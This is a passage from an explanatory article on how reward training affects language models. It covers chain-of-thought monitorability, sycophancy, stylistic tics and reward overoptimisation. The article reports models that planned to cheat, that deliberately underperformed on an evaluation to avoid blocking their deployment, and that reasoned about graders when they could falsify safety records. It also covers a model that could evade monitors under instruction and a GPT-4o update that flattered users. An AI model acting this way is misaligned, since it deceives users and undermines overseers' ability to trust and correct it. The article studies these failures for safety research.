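- **Saved copies from other developers.** If "watchers"-style changes appear during outcome-only training in unrelated models, the default view gains a lot. If meanings stay stable without any training on the reasoning, it loses.
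- **Runs with different starting data.** A developer could train copies of one base model on either clean English reasoning or o3-like reasoning, then apply the same reward to both. Stable English in the first group and odd text in the second would support nostalgebraist. If both drifted, the starting text would matter less than he thinks.
- **Disclosure.** Developers could say which models had rewards or SFT applied to their reasoning, and at what stage. At present, outsiders mostly have to guess.

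### What drift costs a reader

People read a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing, and they can use other models to read it at scale. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models' reasoning often contained explicit plans to cheat on a task, with phrases like "Let's hack", and that a second model could flag them. A monitor that looks for plain statements of intent may miss the same intent in altered words, for example by treating "The scoreboard might check this" as a remark about a game.

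Even a reader who knows the vocabulary may not be able to tell why the model acted as it did. In one test, the instructions indicated that a high score on a set of questions would block the model's deployment. The pre-safety version of o3 wrote at length about what the test was for, concluded that it should show "cunning", and deliberately answered badly. Schoen says experiments did not establish whether this reasoning caused the behaviour. He thinks such traces are so rambling and so dependent on the model's own terms that they fit several incompatible explanations.

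OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, to measure how useful a model's reasoning is to a monitor. The paper defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour. Some evaluations change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the hint affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solution methods and test whether the monitor can identify the one the model used. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated.

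OpenAI combined the results into a score called g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it correctly passes)

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears no honest work. The score depends on both the reasoning and the monitor, so a better monitor can partly make up for reasoning that is hard to read.

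Monitors given the reasoning did much better than those given only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs, where it rose in the early steps and then changed little. This is reassuring about the overall effect of reward training on monitoring at that scale, but two runs are few, and OpenAI warned that much larger ones might behave differently. The result is also compatible with some drift in vocabulary, since a monitor can still work despite odd words if the important statements remain clear.

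A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". Asking a model follow-up questions about what it had done also made it easier to monitor, especially after short reasoning. The improvement was smaller when the monitor was given only the model's answers and not the new reasoning behind them.

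### Readable reasoning that leaves things out

Illegible reasoning is hard to understand, while unfaithful reasoning misrepresents or omits what led to the answer and can be written in perfect English. A trace full of "watchers" may be faithful, in which case readers can understand it by learning the vocabulary. Learning the vocabulary doesn't help them find the real reason when a clear and sensible explanation leaves it out.

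In one of OpenAI's evaluations, readable text was probably not enough for monitoring. Its models were very hard to monitor on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is flattering the user. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a more ambiguous case, in which a model can falsify safety records. Between the late stage of capabilities training and o3's release, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. They say they can't yet tell whether the model stopped basing its choices on who was watching or stopped writing that down.

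Hard tasks seem to ease one of the two problems and worsen the other. They force a model to write down more of its thinking. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to make use of a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue. If Jose's result for QwQ is right, however, hard tasks also make the writing less legible.

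The main concern about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, is that its reasoning reveals too little. The model, which OpenAI began rolling out in September 2026, scored lower than earlier models on the standard monitorability evaluations. Its system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, describes this as the reasoning containing less incriminating information about misbehaviour. The decline appeared in tests that did not instruct the model to evade monitoring. The Stack quotes the card as reporting "significantly lower" monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

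OpenAI also ran adversarial tests in which it instructed Astra to evade its monitors. Evading them requires some control over what appears in the reasoning. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* used a simple test of such control in small models: it told them not to write "determine", a word they normally used in most solutions, and measured how far its use fell. OpenAI's test was much closer to the real concern. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It found no evidence of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

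The cause of the decline in monitorability is uncertain. Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that runs text through some of the network's layers repeatedly before producing the next token. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) explains that part of the reasoning therefore never appears in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the first press report on the technique had caused undue alarm. OpenAI attributes little or none of the lost monitorability to recurrent depth, according to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, whose author doubts this. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend, that monitoring the chain of thought currently has no good substitute, and that the company was still investigating the cause.

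## How rewards change the style of finished answers

A model's reasoning can drift because nobody scores it. Developers do score its finished answers, often with a reward model that responds to tone, layout and word choice as well as content. If the reward model scores a stylistic habit slightly too highly, training makes that habit more common.

### What a comparison teaches a reward model

Most reward models use the formula given earlier for RLHF, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers one of them. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Training lowers −log P over many pairs, where P is the predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one. Each pair pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − P, so the push is 0.5 if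 the reward model gives both answers an even chance and 0.12 if it already gives the chosen answer an 88% chance.

The data record which answer raters chose but not why, so a reward model can learn to reward any feature that is more common in the chosen answers. Suppose every pair has one correct and one wrong answer, and raters, who care only about correctness, pick the correct one 90% of the time. Suppose also that the correct answer is longer in 70% of pairs. Raters then choose the longer answer 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). A reward model that could recognise correct answers would learn to score them 2.2 points higher and ignore length. One that could measure only length would score the longer answer 0.66 points higher. A real reward model detects some errors and misses others, so it partly uses length as a proxy for correctness.

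When the reward model scores longer answers higher, the policy can raise its reward by writing more, without becoming more correct. At the optimal balance between reward and KL penalty, with β = 0.1, a reward lead of 0.66 points multiplies a text's odds relative to another text by about 760. Writing longer answers is also easier than getting more of them right. Once the policy pads its wrong answers too, length no longer indicates correctness, but the reward model still scores it higher.

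Raters may also like a feature for its own sake, but votes make this hard to distinguish from liking the better work that the feature happens to accompany. micjm's *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model* (2026) studies a site where people vote on the work of competing models. An automated classifier compared the models' closing messages in about 3,000 contests and picked the more condescending one. Across 12 models, the more condescending ones tended to rank higher with voters, with a correlation of 0.57. Voters might like condescension, or the more capable models might also be more condescending. With so few models, the link could also be chance (p = 0.052). In any of these cases, a reward model trained on those votes could learn to favour condescension.

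### Longer answers

One way to look for such an effect is to add length to the Bradley–Terry formula as a separate term:

log-odds that A wins = (quality of A − quality of B) + b × (length of A − length of B)

The value of b that best fits the votes shows how well length predicts winning after allowing for each model's overall quality. Chatbot Arena is a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. LMSYS (2024), the group behind it, adjusted the site's ranking for length and for markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. An adjustment like this may go too far, since some long answers win because they contain more useful information.

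In *A Long Way to Go* (2024), Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that RLHF training raised reward mostly by making answers longer. A reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the SFT model.

### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the source of this behavior in human comparisons of answers. They had a language model label features of each answer, such as whether it was truthful or matched the user's views, and measured how well each feature predicted the human choices. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

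On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

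The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a small user trial. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update. The trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because it measured much the same kind of approval that the new reward had increased.

### Favoured words

Thomas Juzek and Zina Ward have studied why models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". In an experiment that imitated the rating stage of RLHF, their participants tended to prefer versions of a text that contained certain words. Even a slight preference can change a model's style. In the earlier example with three replies, a verbal tic worth a tenth of a point eventually appeared in nearly all the model's answers.

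OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a particular reward. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began counting its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

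The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. The words were especially common in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response mentioned the word about 78 times as often as a response without that personality.

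The playful instructions could explain some of this, but the words had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other rollouts for the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the rollouts with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. That figure measures how often these rollouts scored higher, not by how much. The creature words may have earned the extra reward themselves, or they may have accompanied a playful tone that did. Training would reinforce them either way, because of the credit-assignment problem described earlier.

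OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions as in samples with them.

Training the model on its own text could then make the habit self-sustaining. Playful rollouts earn a high reward, and some of them contain a creature word, so the word becomes more common in later rollouts. Developers use some of those rollouts for SFT, which makes the model even more likely to produce the word. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

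OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered them out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress them. This rise is consistent with the loop through reused text, but OpenAI did not report training a comparison model without that text, so it is unclear how much of the rise the loop caused.

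### The dense prose of coding agents

In 2026 many users had a different complaint, that the models' prose was too compressed to follow. The complaint was most common about coding agents, which read and edit software over many steps and then report what they did. People nicknamed the style "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as very short statements about complicated relationships, written in compact technical vocabulary such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". He built a program that translates Claudish into plainer English.

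Deng points out that many of these words already exist in some technical field, and that the model combines terms from more fields than one person is likely to know. He has also caught himself calling things "byte-identical". If people pick up the models' vocabulary, current human writing becomes a less reliable baseline for measuring drift.

A user's account on slhck.info separates the style into three layers. The mildest is stock phrases such as "Honest caveat". The second is compressed half-sentences with nouns used as adjectives, such as "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". The third and worst affects whole documents. When asked to revise a report, Claude may write the new version for someone who has read the old one. It may label findings "Retracted" and put a table of changes at the front, even though a new reader can't tell what was retracted.

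### Counting the hard constructions

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted features that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty.

| Feature | Example from a model | Why it may slow a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "leave the job you hate" | The object comes before its verb, and no word marks the start of the clause |
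| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader has to reclassify the word |
| Lifeless subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers use this distinction to work out a sentence's structure |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | It can be unclear which nouns belong together |
| Long gaps between related words | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | The reader has to remember "guitar" until "teaches" |
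| Rare word pairs | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | The next word is hard to predict |

They collected text from 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier, including four Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.6, and the other five were small open models. Twelve of the 14 held ten casual conversations each. The nine leading models also spent 45 sessions searching small software projects for bugs, and all 14 wrote school essays. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the human user.

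Such counts depend on content as well as style, since a technical subject may need long strings of nouns. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which changes the wording but roughly preserves the meaning. If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the model could have expressed the same content while using that feature less.

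For almost all the leading models, the originals had more rare word pairs than the round-trip versions. They also generally had more nouns used as verbs, more inanimate subjects with lively verbs, and more relative clauses without "that". Relative clauses with "that" or "which" were less common in the originals, so the models seem to tend to leave out optional words. Long gaps and stacked nouns showed a similar pattern in chat and coding, but not in the essays.

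Machine translation tends to push any text towards common wording, so human writing would probably lose some of these features too. But text from the small models (the Llama models and the base version of Olmo 3) changed little after going through the same translation software, which is some evidence that translation alone doesn't explain the loss.

Clark and colleagues also found that all nine leading models used more rare word pairs than people did, and more inanimate subjects with lively verbs. They could make this comparison only for essays, because they had no separate human figures for these features in chat and coding. The human essays were by American school students, and although all of them had high marks, an experienced adult writer might also use rarer word pairs than a teenager. For the other features, the human baseline for chat was film and television subtitles, which differ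 from advice about buying a house in other ways besides authorship.

The leading models differed a good deal from one another. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

The study shows that the models use constructions associated with reading difficulty, but it did not include a reading experiment, so the claim that people find the text harder is an inference. The inference is strongest for rare word pairs, because people read predictable words faster and their brains respond less strongly to them (Oh and Linzen, 2026). It is weaker for some other features. "The job you hate", for example, counts as a difficult clause but is ordinary spoken English, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that such clauses cause less trouble when they are familiar. Researchers could test the inference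 directly by timing people as they read the original sentences and the round-trip versions, then asking them questions about the content.

### Did a pressure to be brief cause it?

Clark and colleagues suggest that the style comes from the growing use of RLVR. People comparing answers are likely to reject one they can't follow, but an automatic check on code or mathematics doesn't measure whether anyone could follow the answer. Models also have a limited context window, the amount of text they can process at once, which may lead training to favour packing more information into fewer tokens. RLHF is less likely to create this pressure because it tends to reward longer answers.

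They tested part of the explanation on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. It received a structured description of an event and had to express it in one English sentence. They trained it with GRPO, using the reward

reward = (1 if correct and properly formatted, otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens

Most events had a shorter and a longer correct wording, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". People include the optional "that" more often when the words after it are hard to predict.

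With a KL penalty, the ideal policy shifts the balance between the two wordings by a fixed amount:

log-odds of the short wording = log-odds in the reference model + λ × tokens saved / β

Suppose the reference model uses each wording half the time and the short one saves one token. At β = 0.04, the value in the experiment, a length penalty of 0.01 per token would raise the short wording's share to 56%, and a penalty of 0.1 would raise it to 92%. The trained models did shift towards the short wordings as the penalty grew. Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the models leave out the optional "that" more than 98% of the time, whatever the context.

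The runs without either penalty also lost the mix of the two wordings found in human text. Both wordings earned the same reward, yet the short wording's share ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed. The reward for correctness let the choice drift in either direction, much like the loss of variety described earlier. The length penalty made it drift towards the short wording every time.

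The models also began to leave out "that" after "sure" and "so", although these wordings were not part of the training task. Only one of four less closely related wording choices shifted, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only without the KL penalty. These results fit a learned habit of dropping certain words better than a general preference for dense language.

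More evidence comes from Olmo 3, whose developers released versions from several stages of training. Changes under round-trip translation were larger for the instruction-trained model than for the base model, and largest for the reasoning model. This is what the explanation predicts, but the versions' training differed in example texts as well as rewards. The reasoning model also ran with different background instructions, because its software discarded the ones the other models received.

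Much of the figurative language is hard to explain as an effort to be brief. One GPT-5.6 model wrote that "sometimes chaos has a 1099", an American tax form, and then continued the joke for another clause. A plain statement would probably have been shorter. A reward for lively style could encourage such writing, as the Nerdy reward encouraged mentions of goblins, but nobody has shown that one did so here.

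Opus 5.5 also shows that a leading model can perform well without prose as dense as its predecessor's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as a major improvement on Opus 5 that costs 40% less to run. Opus 5's dense prose could still have been a side effect of how Anthropic trained it. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) concludes from the same comparison that developers can choose to train for readability.

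### Other possible causes

None of the rival explanations for dense prose has an experiment behind it, although some have indirect evidence.

**Writing for other agents.** Coding agents write a lot of text that only they or other agents will read, and these readers may already have the context. According to slhck.info, Claude's prose becomes more compressed the longer it has been reasoning and using tools on its own. Consistent with this, Clark and colleagues found smaller effects in essays written from a single prompt than in long chats and coding sessions. But they analysed only messages addressed to the user, and the constructions were common even in casual conversations where the model had no tools, so models evidently don't need to be writing for another agent to use them. They might still have learned the habit in agent work and carried it over, as happened with the goblins. This is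 conjecture, but researchers could test it by having a model report on the same task to a person and to another agent.

**Learning from earlier models.** The goblin case shows that a tic can pass into a later model through reused text, and developers now take many of their SFT examples from other models. This could explain why several companies' models share the dense style, but not how the style began. Copying has not made the models uniform, however. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles* reports that a classifier could use word choices to identify which of five models had written a text, with 97% accuracy. OpenAI found the goblins by searching its training data. Without a similar search for stacked nouns or missing "that"s, this explanation of Claudish is also conjecture.

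A company might deliberately give its model a terse, technical style. The instructions built into the company's products can't explain the results, because Clark and colleagues ran all nine leading models through the same independent software with almost identical instructions. One user's logs also suggest that such habits come from the model. In *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, the user switched from Claude Fable to Opus 5 partway through a session and changed nothing else. Fable had put 11 em dashes in its code comments, while Opus 5 generally used double hyphens.

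A company could still have trained the style into the model on purpose, but some evidence points against this for Claude. Anthropic's guide to prompting Claude Fable 5.1 describes "mannered prose" as metaphor and flourish in place of direct statements, which sounds like a fault. Menow's *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins "comme une IA"* reports that Anthropic also worked on clarity and writing quality for Opus 5.5.

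**Training on code edits.** The account on slhck.info suggests that reward training focuses on changes to code, where it is often right to report what changed since the last version. This would explain why some revised documents read like lists of corrections. The guess is reasonable, but no measurements support it.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

Two organisations measured how Claude's style changed when Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 5 in September 2026. Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) compared AI-written articles on 9,974 topics with human articles on the same topics written before ChatGPT. Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, analysed replies from its own site in August and September. IT之家's *AI 写作特征减少* (2026) reports Arena's figures. The table also uses exact values from Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains* for Graphite's study.

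| Measure | Text | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from human word use | Articles | 0.064 | 0.052 |
| Mannered prose, from 0 to 100 | Articles | 16.75 | 10.57 |
| Overused words, phrases and patterns | Articles | 2,666 | 2,548 |
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | Articles | 2.92 | 0.015 |
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | Chat replies | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | Chat replies | 6.10 | 1.64 |
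| Words per sentence | Chat replies | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Words per reply | Chat replies | 453 | 481 |

The divergence here is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when a word appears in only one distribution. By this measure, Opus 5.5's word choice was 19% closer to human writing. Together with the counts by Clark and colleagues, this is fairly good evidence of a real change, since the studies used different kinds of text and different measures.

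The change was uneven. Em dashes almost disappeared, falling from above the human rate to well below it. The number of overused expressions fell by only 4%, but Graphite counts any expression the model uses at least twice as often as people do, so one that falls from ten times the human rate to three times still counts. Even so, Opus 5.5 wrote "this matters" 116 times as often as people. It mostly dropped "is genuinely", which Opus 5 used 26 times as often as people, but it wrote "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 did. Menow reports that Arena also found more hedging words such as "perhaps" and "probably". Developers can train away a habit that readers complain about, but other habits may replace it.

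By these measures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes plainer prose than Claude Opus 5.5 but has a less human vocabulary. Astra's divergence from human word use was 0.109, about twice that of Opus 5.5 and slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.101. For example, Clubic notes that "does not establish" appeared 275 times as often in Astra's articles as in those of Opus 5.5. Astra's mannered-prose score was 1.2 times the human score, compared with 1.6 times for Opus 5.5. Astra also used em dashes 95% less often than GPT-5.

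*Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Graphite, a digital marketing agency, gave all the models one fixed prompt and did not ask them to imitate human authors or avoid known tics. Graphite's results therefore describe only the models' default style. The mannered-prose scores have a further weakness, because Claude Opus 5 assigned them. It was not told which model had written each article, but its scores may still reflect standards of style it acquired in its own training.

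## Why true quality can fall while the measured score rises

If a reward model slightly overvalues long answers, training can raise the score by making answers longer without making them better. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

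A reward model is a proxy, a measurable signal that developers optimise in place of what they want. Optimising it sometimes raises quality by less than the proxy indicates. In other cases, quality starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation. Random error in the proxy can explain why quality rises less than expected, but it can't by itself explain why quality falls.

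### Picking the best of many answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The model's parameters don't change, but the answers users see are a biased sample of what it would normally write.

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy equals true quality plus independent noise with the same variance, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If we pick the answer with the highest proxy score out of 100, its score will therefore be about 3.5 on average. Half of that is noise on average, so the answer's true quality is about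 1.8. Picking by true quality would have given an answer with an average quality of 2.5.

In general, when both averages are zero,

expected true quality = proxy score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise had three times the variance of quality, the winner would score 5.0 and have a true quality of only 1.25. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the formula for normally distributed quality and noise, and shows that it holds approximately when the noise is very small. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) sort the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law into four types and call this one regressional. Under this mechanism, the score exaggerates the gain, but an answer with a higher score is still better on average.

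### What it takes for quality to fall

True quality can fall when a model's answers move outside the range where the proxy was accurate. Suppose the answers used to train a reward model run from 100 to 300 words, and the longer ones are better. The reward model learns a score that rises in a straight line with length, but true quality peaks at 400 words, after which readers lose patience. With length L in hundreds of words, let true quality be L − L²/8 and the learned score 0.375 + 0.5 × L.

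| Length in words | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| 300 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 400 | 2.38 | 2.00 |
| 800 | 4.38 | 0.00 |
| 1,200 | 6.38 | −6.00 |

The reward model is never off by more than about 0.13 on answers like those it learned from, so a test on similar answers would not reveal a problem. But a policy that maximises the reward model's score would still write terrible answers. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism extremal.

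The causal type can occur in answers of ordinary length, as in the earlier example of a policy that pads its answers because the reward model uses length as a sign of correctness. Quality does not change unless the padding makes the answers worse. In the adversarial type, the policy actively manipulates the proxy, as some agents do when they exploit tests.

A proxy can also fail because its errors are larger for some answers than for others. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which quality is again normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for answers more than 1 point above or below the average. For the ordinary answers in between, its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the proxy looks unbiased. But about one answer in 800 is an ordinary one that scores above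 6 because of a large positive error, while only one in a billion has a true quality above 6. Picking the highest-scoring answer therefore can't bring average quality above 1, however many answers one samples.

### Rare and enormous errors

The size of the largest errors also matters. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model in KL divergence.

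Suppose that in the reference model's answers, the chance of a reward error above t is 1/t³ for large t. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion answers. A policy that produced such errors once in 100 answers would raise the average reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the reference model. A policy that produced errors above a million once in 100,000 answers would also raise the average by at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the errors were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

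In 99,999 of every 100,000 answers, the policy in the example writes exactly what the reference model would write. Its answers are therefore no better on average than the reference model's, provided true quality is not also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", and a KL penalty hardly discourages it.

They also prove that if error and quality are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors also lead to different outcomes when one keeps only answers whose score exceeds some threshold, which is close to what best-of-n does. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, average quality returns to its starting level as the threshold rises, because a huge score then almost always results from a huge error. If the error is light-tailed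 and independent, quality keeps rising, though this result requires slightly stronger conditions than the one for the KL penalty.

The catastrophic result shows only that such policies exist. Training is unlikely to find them because it can reinforce only what the model samples, and an event with a probability of one in 10^18 will not be sampled in practice. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together. The problem can't arise when the reward is bounded, as with a check that returns 0 or 1. But capping an unbounded reward can also do harm. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

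Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores on sampled text looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score unusually highly. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, but would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence because the sequence was so improbable. They did not search every possible text, but the result suggests that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical threat to these models.

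### Measuring the rise and fall

Finding where true quality peaks requires judging a very large number of answers, and paying people to judge them all is too expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead took the reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

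The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth pattern appears only in the average over many prompts.

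They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n this has an exact formula. Rank all possible answers by proxy score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at position u by n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the answers that best-of-n returns gives

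KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats (calculated from unrounded values), and for n = 1,000 it is 5.91 nats. Even n = 60,000 gives only about 10 nats, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold score, measured relative to the initial policy:

- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
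- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b). The reinforcement learning curve has slope a − b − b × log d, so it peaks when log d = a/b − 1. Substituting these values of d into the curves gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
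| Peak at d = | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b × e^(a/b − 1) |
| Back to initial quality at d = | a/b | e^(a/b) |

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, quality under best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. All the gain would be gone at four times that divergence. Under reinforcement learning, the gain would be gone at e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at its own peak, so by these curves quality declines more slowly past the peak.

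Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. It then predicted the gold score well up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable because its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right for very small changes.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a smaller b. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, although the larger policy started with a higher score and gained less.

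Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and *a* to regressional error. They attribute *b* mostly to extremal error, since a larger reward model should score unfamiliar text more accurately. The experiment doesn't test this interpretation directly, but a theorem by Kwa and colleagues adds some support. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not have made true quality fall, so if OpenAI's reward models had light-tailed errors like the open ones, those errors must have depended on quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that text which triggers a large error also tends to have features that people dislike. They note that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors instead.

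### A KL penalty worked like stopping early

Developers add a KL penalty partly in the hope of preventing overoptimisation. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, they found that it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence from the initial policy but did not change the gold score. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

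They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes at each step, and they could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

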